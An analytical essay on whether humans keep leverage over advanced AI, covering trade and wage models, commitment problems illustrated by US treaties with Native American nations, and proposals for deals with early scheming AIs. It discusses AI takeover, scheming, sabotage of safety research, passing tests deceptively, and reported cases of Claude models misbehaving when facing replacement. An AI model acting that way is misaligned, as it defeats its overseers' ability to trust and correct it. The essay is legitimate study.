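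They are fairly optimistic that AI will be limited by a shortage of chips rather than energy. An AI short of energy might invent working fusion reactors and then run short of chips. A more capable AI also has a higher opportunity cost, so human help could become more valuable to it as it improves. Smith adds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. But a superintelligence might find much cheaper ways to make chips, and it would then want all the energy it could get.

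In a preface to a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that the argument holds only if AI faces limits that people do not share. He recommends laws to keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. His original argument also assumed that humans would own the AI. If humans could only stop trading, they could not enforce either the laws or their ownership.

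### Trade that doesn't pay enough to live on

Even where comparative advantage holds, it doesn't guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that there may not be a job for everyone who wants one, and wages may not stay above any particular level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't determine who gets the gains. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after cars arrived, but as Smith notes, the city land under their stables and the effort of caring for them became more valuable in other uses, and the number of horses fell steeply.

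Suppose a person's work is worth 5 a day to an AI, and the land and energy keeping that person alive would be worth 8 a day if the AI used them itself. Hiring the person is better for the AI than leaving them idle, but seizing the land and energy would gain it 3 a day more than hiring, even after losing the person's work. If the person goes on strike, the AI would gain the full 8 from seizing these resources, so the strike makes seizure more attractive.

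In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guessed that there was roughly a one-in-three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Barnett stresses that low wages need not mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity. That is a fair point about welfare, but it doesn't help a party that can only protect itself by withholding something, because someone living on dividends has nothing to withhold if the AI stops paying them.

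Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the broader objection in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both, but trade still cuts its work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. This result depends on Sylvania's workers continuing to exist and keeping their land. Since trade saves Freedonia only one hour, it would do better to take Sylvania's land if that saved two hours.

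Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence collecting solar energy wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, but the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he wouldn't give that to a stranger. Nor would he pay $77 for a cookie he could buy for less elsewhere. Humans could trade for their sunlight only by using it to produce something worth more to the superintelligence than whatever it could produce with the same light.

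Yudkowsky's essay shows that a gain from trade is too weak a test of whether humans would still have something to withhold. The trade must be worth more to the AI than everything it could get by using the humans' land and energy itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could meet this condition, but the essay doesn't estimate what human work would be worth. It also sets aside what an AI would lose in taking over Earth, which might be a lot if people could still fight it.

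### Why the economy would not miss us

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, is supplementary, so the economy can grow without more of it.

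If AI left a bottleneck to people, the rest of the economy would expand until the fixed supply of human work held it back. Moving some computing power to the bottleneck would then yield more than adding to what was already abundant. In the long run, AI therefore works on every bottleneck, though people may work on them too. Restrepo explains that this is consistent with comparative advantage, because a large country trading with a small one may make both goods itself.

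In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills, output becomes

Y = A(Q + cL)

where Q is the total computing power, L is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. A worker earns Ac, exactly what it would cost to replace them. As Q grows, wages stay at Ac and labour's share of output falls towards zero.

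As a rough guide to c, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, eight billion people would perform about 8 × 10²⁷. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹, far below the total for human brains, but cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Once computing capacity reached 10³⁰, people would produce less than 1% of output.

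The workers in Restrepo's model are not necessarily poor. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AI. To prove this, Restrepo supposes that a group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what it always did. Because they could earn their old wages there, their work must be worth at least as much outside. The argument is weaker if land or energy is also scarce, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. It also assumes that the AI leaves the zone alone, which humans could not enforce if they can only withhold cooperation.

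Even well-paid workers would have no leverage in this economy. The formula implies that the owners of computing power earn AQ whether or not anyone works, because each worker is paid everything they add. If every human went on strike, they would lose their wages without reducing the owners' income. A single AI that paid workers less than Ac would have a reason to keep them. As with Klein and Leffler's sellers, the stronger party must profit from the trade for the threat of ending it to have any effect.

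Workers may lose their leverage suddenly. If chips are plentiful and AI progress depends on new algorithms, Restrepo finds that people whose work AI still can't do may earn a large premium, but their wages drop sharply when AI learns the last task that uses their skills. Until then, they can do real harm by stopping work, though a new algorithm could end that leverage without warning.

### Trading with ants

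Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an argument about ants. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, replies that ants could do a lot of work we would happily pay for, such as cleaning pipes, driving other insects off crops and mending cracks in places people can't reach.

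Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. They might keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for perhaps $5 a day. We could take almost none of this work by force, since killing the ants would leave us only their dirt and crumbs. Grace argues that trade fails because we can't tell ants what we want or promise to pay them for it. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would disappear.

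The reply shows that a huge difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade. But the ants in the example can do things that people can't. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, though not necessarily as soon as AI becomes powerful. An AI that could explain a cleaning job to ants could probably also design a tiny robot to do it, and would then need the ants only if the robot cost more.

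Grace also suggests that we would pay ants just to leave our houses. An AI might similarly pay people to move off land it wanted, but never more than it would cost to remove them. The payment would depend on how much trouble people could cause by staying, and it would end once they had moved.

### The round in which the threat fails

An AI may start cheating while human work is still useful to it. In the trust game, the strong party gets 2 from honest trade and 6 from cheating. Suppose an AI is the strong party, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. Its outside option starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 each round as it builds machines to do human work. Humans trade until the AI first cheats, then stop for good.

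In each round, the AI can cheat, or trade honestly and cheat in the next round. Its choice doesn't affect what it gets after that, so only these two rounds matter. If it waits, it gets 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. If it cheats now, it gets 6 plus 0.9 times the next round's outside option.

| Round | Outside option in the next round | Cheat now | Wait one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.09 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.90 | 7.4 |
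| 15 | 1.5 | 7.35 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 7.44 | 7.4 |

The AI cheats in round 16. Its machines then earn it 1.5 a round, so honest trade is still worth 0.5 more than doing without humans, but that is no longer enough to deter it. An AI with a δ of 0.99 would not cheat until round 20, just before its machines could fully replace the trade.

If humans know this schedule, round 16 works like a known last round, and trade unravels back to the start. Uncertainty about the timing can prevent this. Suppose instead that the AI's outside option stays at 0, but each round brings some chance of a breakthrough that lets it replace humans completely. If nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come, the AI has a reason to stay honest until then, as long as the chance is no more than about 26% a round. If its machines already earn it 1 a round, the limit falls to about 11%.

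Salib agreed in the interview with Filan that a tax on AI transactions would slightly lower the value of cooperation, which could lead an AI that was nearly indifferent between cooperation and conflict to choose conflict.

### Which tasks still need people

Salib and Goldstein (2026) say people are still far better than AI at most work that involves handling complicated physical objects, such as folding laundry. But the reports they cite on laundry-folding robots date from 2022 and 2024, which makes them weak evidence about robots in 2026. Salib and Goldstein also don't expect the divide between physical and digital work to last very long.

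They do think some scattered human advantages could last longer. AI developers may struggle to get training data for some tasks, and robots may lack the sense of touch that delicate work requires. AI systems have also failed at surprisingly simple tasks, which makes it hard to predict what they will master next. People would have no advantage left only if AI became more efficient than them at every task it values.

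The number of tasks that people do better than an AI is a poor measure of their leverage. The AI could lose their help with a thousand supplementary tasks and keep growing. But if it needed people for a single bottleneck, such as repairing the machines that make its chips, a strike there could stop its growth. Human leverage therefore depends on which of the AI's operations would fail if people stopped working, and how soon the AI could restore them.

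If human leverage depends on one bottleneck, such as repair work, only the few people who do that work hold it. The AI could treat them generously and cheat everyone else, just as the ruler in the merchant guild model could favor some traders and cheat others when traders acted alone. Other people would be protected only if the repair workers were willing to strike on their behalf.

### What humans could refuse to give

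Physical work is the easiest remaining resource to withhold while robots are scarce. An AI could try to force people to work, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that coercion works badly when a job requires skills useful only to one employer. However, the work in demand would probably include building robots, and each new robot improves the AI's outside option. Refusing to build robots would protect human leverage longer than building them and striking later. Robot builders would probably be very well paid during the transition, though, so they would have a strong reason to continue.

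Legal title helps humans only if the AI needs someone who respects it. Orano's claim to the uranium in Niger had some force because Niger needed buyers, but an AI that used the uranium itself would not need any. Title might still matter if several AIs had agreed to respect property, including human property. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI with no use for human work might also buy resources from people who value them less than it does. That reason to trade would last only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

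An AI can't take genuine consent by force, because people who agree under threat haven't freely consented. But withholding consent gives people leverage only over an AI that cares about having it. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain tasks. People would then offer something that no machine could replace, but a few people might be enough to provide it. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes, we still keep horses largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. An AI much more persuasive than people might also get their consent by offering very little in return.

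Humans can't easily withhold information about themselves once they have shared it, because the AI can keep a copy. They could refuse to reveal what they currently want or how a new medicine makes them feel, which the AI might find harder to work out from old records, though it could still learn a great deal by watching them. The AI would need this information only if its plans involved people, so an AI that had stopped trading with humans might have little reason to ask for it.

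## Judging promises made before power shifts

Humans may have less to bargain with once AI systems no longer depend on them. Before then, humans could, for instance, let an AI grow more powerful in return for a promised share of its later gains. But by the time the AI had to keep that promise, humans might have nothing left to withhold. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A company faces the same problem when it builds a mine in a country that could later seize it.

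### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys resources they could have divided. Sometimes each side hides its real strength to get a better deal. The two sides may also want something they can't divide, though Fearon thought this was rare. Sometimes one side can't commit to keeping the deal, which is a particular problem if it expects to grow stronger.

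Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. State A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year, because state B is growing. The winner takes all the income from then on, and a war costs each side 10.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, while B can expect 30. War wastes 20, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 160 and B 40. But A can receive at most 100 this year, so B would have to hand over another 60 next year. By then, B could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it won't accept less. A needs at least 150 and B will end up with at least 70, but there is only 200 to divide. A therefore attacks this year, even if B sincerely promises to pay.

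Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such failures. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40%, B could get just 50 by fighting next year, so peace would be possible. B could also make the original deal work by giving A an extra 20 from its savings this year. A would then need only 30 next year, the amount B would be willing to leave it.

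A party that can't attack can still refuse to help the other side grow stronger. Fearon noted that refusing matters when the thing on offer is a source of power, such as strategic territory, because handing it over weakens the giver in the next negotiation.

### Treaties on the American frontier

The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, many of them to buy land. As Kades explains in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), the settlers who followed spread disease and thinned the game, which weakened the nations that still held land nearby. The nations also couldn't look for a better offer, since only the federal government could acquire their land, as the Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823).

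Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled the choice between seizing land and buying it. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the choice depends on the relative costs of fighting and bargaining. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, and clear land rights lower the cost of bargaining.

The likely result of a war also affects the price. Suppose that a piece of land is worth 100 to each side, a war would cost each side 10, and the nation that owns the land has a 30% chance of winning. The nation could expect 20 from fighting and the government could expect 60, so they can agree on any price between 20 and 40. If the nation's chance of winning falls to 10%, the range drops to between 0 and 20, and the government pays less without fighting. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested this idea on actual treaties and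 concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

At first, fighting was destructive and expensive. Kades reports that King Philip's War of the 1670s killed one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's adult men and damaged or destroyed more than half its towns. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress to buy land because it would cost less than war.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties between the United States and Native American nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. Congress stopped making treaties with these nations in 1871. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, quotes Anderson's estimate that the Mexican War of the 1840s led to almost 11 more battles a year, and the Civil War to about 25 more.

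Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the growth of a permanent army. Settlers who wanted land had previously fought for it themselves or relied on local militias. Once the army did the fighting, taxpayers bore the cost, and officers could win promotion.

The timing also fits other explanations. By mid-century the frontier was reaching the Plains, where nations that followed the bison had less clearly defined land rights. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* objects to blaming the government alone, because settlers were violent too.

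Counting treaties also doesn't show whether anyone kept them. In the 1830s, when treaties still outnumbered battles, the United States expelled the Cherokees from the Southeast under a treaty that only a minority faction of Cherokees had signed. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) cites an estimate that the expulsion cost the government 3% of a year's national output.

The Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, and gave up the land before they could be sure of being paid. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that the government then failed to pay as agreed. After a crop failure in 1862 left the Sioux desperate for food, they fought to recover the land. The army defeated them within weeks, and the government hanged 38 of them.

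### Promises that held

Some promises did last. Under the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, the United States still sends cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations based in what is now New York, which costs it little. But in the 1960s it wanted a dam that would flood land the same treaty had guaranteed to the Seneca, one of those nations, and it broke the promise to build it.

Courts have sometimes enforced more valuable promises. In *United States v. Washington* (1974), a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the fish that could safely be caught in their traditional fishing places. The tribes couldn't have forced the state to comply, but the federal courts could. However, the tribes had waited more than a century for the ruling.

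In the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, French settlers called Acadians lived peacefully alongside the Mi'kmaq in what is now Atlantic Canada. Candela and Geloso studied this peace, which did not depend on a strong government. Both societies made decisions largely by consensus, so the few people who might have gained from a war couldn't easily impose its burdens on everyone else. Trade alone probably doesn't explain the peace, because settlers and Native Americans fought in Quebec and New England despite a much larger fur trade there.

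The peace did not protect the Mi'kmaq once the balance of power changed. Britain deported the Acadians in 1755 and defeated France soon after. Settlers came to outnumber the Mi'kmaq by more than twenty to one, and the Mi'kmaq had little choice but to accept British terms. Britain gave them reservations, which it then gradually shrank.

### Would a superintelligence repay a favour?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the Europeans who drove tribes off treaty land were, from their own point of view, in the last round of the game. This was because the tribes could no longer retaliate and the Europeans had no spotless reputation to lose.

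Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI that humans could still shut down but let grow because it promises them a large share of the resources it will later control. Once the AI had become a superintelligence, humans would have done their part and couldn't punish it for breaking its word.

A superintelligence might still keep its promise out of something like honour, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. They think people evolved a general dislike of cheating because natural selection could produce that more easily than an ability to judge when a good reputation would be useful. AI training works differently, so it would probably produce different shortcuts. Even if training gave an AI some preference about promises, a superintelligence might satisfy that preference in a strange way that didn't help humans.

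They also argue that a sincere AI couldn't prove its sincerity. In their example, a reckless developer is two months from finishing a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy a more careful lab's AI. The careful lab and its AI would both gain from a deal to stop this. But the lab can't tell whether the AI would keep its word, is lying, or is wrong about what it will want once it is far more intelligent. The AI could offer software for checking its intentions, but the lab couldn't be sure the software worked.

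Yudkowsky and Soares compare the lab to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense only if it has at least an 80% chance of running. But if the sellers realise that the buyer can't tell the difference, they will bring out the broken cars, so the buyer's willingness to trust them makes a bad car more likely.

They allow an exception if humans can predict how the later superintelligence would decide. If humans could do this reliably and released only an AI that would repay them, an AI that wanted to be released would have a reason to become one that keeps its word.

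Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2014 MIRI paper that showed how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates in a one-round prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is completely different. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot can't prove that the other program will cooperate, so it defects too. Superintelligences might be able to read each other in a similar way, but humans can't yet read an AI well enough to predict what its far more capable successor would do.

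The argument that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to repay humans holds only if it wants nothing more from them. If it still valued trade with them, it might honour an old promise so that the trade would continue. Humans would then be relying on the value of the trade rather than on the promise.

### Training an AI to keep its word

On a more hopeful view, developers could train AIs to value keeping their word for its own sake. People sometimes keep promises they could break without punishment, and AIs learn from what people write. An AI that valued keeping its word would also have a reason to preserve that value as it grew more capable, since a successor without it might break the AI's promises.

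Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals after training of this kind, but they expect the habit to break down in a superintelligence. They compare an early AI's promise to one a person made at age four, which few adults would still feel bound by.

Developers could have one version of an AI make a promise, then check whether a more capable version keeps it when breaking it would be to that version's advantage. Repeated success would be evidence that promise-keeping survives some increases in ability. But an AI that planned to break its word once humans could no longer stop it would also have reason to pass these tests.

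### Deals that humans would have to honour

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose a different kind of deal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers to pursue its own goals. The paper calls a schemer early if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor. An early schemer can expect its developers to replace it with a more capable model, which may not share its goals.

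Humans could pay an early scheming AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security flaws. The AI company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend some of the money once the company had confirmed that the AI was helping. The trustees would invest most of the rest until humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

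Suppose a schemer values full control of the future at 100 and has a 0.5% chance of getting it, so resisting humans is worth 0.5. An offer worth 2 is attractive if the schemer thinks humans are at least 25% likely to honor it. If the schemer's chance of gaining control were 10%, it would reject the same offer even if it trusted humans completely. This is why the proposal focuses on early systems.

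In these deals, humans are the strong party. If they broke their promise, the AI couldn't punish them, and they might already have replaced it. But later AIs could learn of the betrayal and refuse to cooperate, as one-time traders do when they see that a strong party has cheated others. Humans who wanted help from later AIs would therefore have a selfish reason to keep their promises.

Later AIs can judge whether developers kept earlier promises only if they can trust what they learn about the past, and developers control much of that information. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that researchers can already train false beliefs into AI systems. An AI might therefore reasonably suspect that an offer was a test, and that its developers would retrain it if it admitted to being misaligned. The taxonomy suggests making some evidence hard to fake, which might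 mean halting some research on implanting false beliefs.

The company could take back even a real payment. The AI may also want something the company can't promise, such as a share of resources that future generations will control.

The taxonomy says that Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* and the Redwood proposal both treat the difficulty of making credible promises to AIs as a major obstacle. The taxonomy is more optimistic about credibility, because humans could choose deals that both sides complete quickly, with payments that are hard to reverse. It is less optimistic that there will be enough time to make such deals. If AI progresses very fast, a model that developers can control without a deal may soon be replaced by one too powerful to accept any payment they could offer.

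Whoever still has something to deliver after the other side has finished has the chance to cheat.

| Deal | Who can cheat at the end | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans let an AI grow, and the superintelligence repays them later | The AI | Its values, or trade it still wants |
| An early AI reveals past sabotage, and humans pay it years later | Humans | Courts, trustees and the hope of dealing with later AIs |
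| Humans pay an early AI now, and it promises never to seize power | The AI | Human oversight, for as long as it works |
| An early AI demonstrates a hidden ability, and humans pay at once | Neither, once both have delivered | Each side can check what it received |

Some deals require trust on both sides. An AI might promise not to sabotage research in return for payment years later, once humans have checked its work. Stastny and colleagues think it would have some reason to keep that promise, because it would be paid only if humans were still in control. But the delay gives humans more time to change their minds about paying.

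### What companies have promised their models

On 4 November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models it used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company existed. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model had about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

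Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons for promising to keep its models' weights. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A model that expects Anthropic to keep its weights may have less reason to resist replacement.

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked Anthropic to standardise the process and give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a pilot support page.

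Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, and Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company interviewed the model. It also kept the model available to paying users, which it had not promised to do. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays and can veto them, but do not edit them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

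In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's original commitments went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. In the interview with Filan, Salib recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company would store GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians, though this was not a promise to the model itself.

Anthropic says it has kept its promise to interview retiring models and done more than it promised for Opus 3. Outsiders can see that Opus 3 is still available, but they can't easily check that Anthropic has kept the weights of every other model. Its commitment to keep the weights also doesn't cover what would happen to them if the company closed.

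Anthropic called preserving the weights a "small and low-cost first step", so keeping that promise is weak evidence that it would keep an expensive one. A promise to pay a misaligned model would be a harder test, especially if the payment came due after Anthropic had replaced the model and no longer needed its help.
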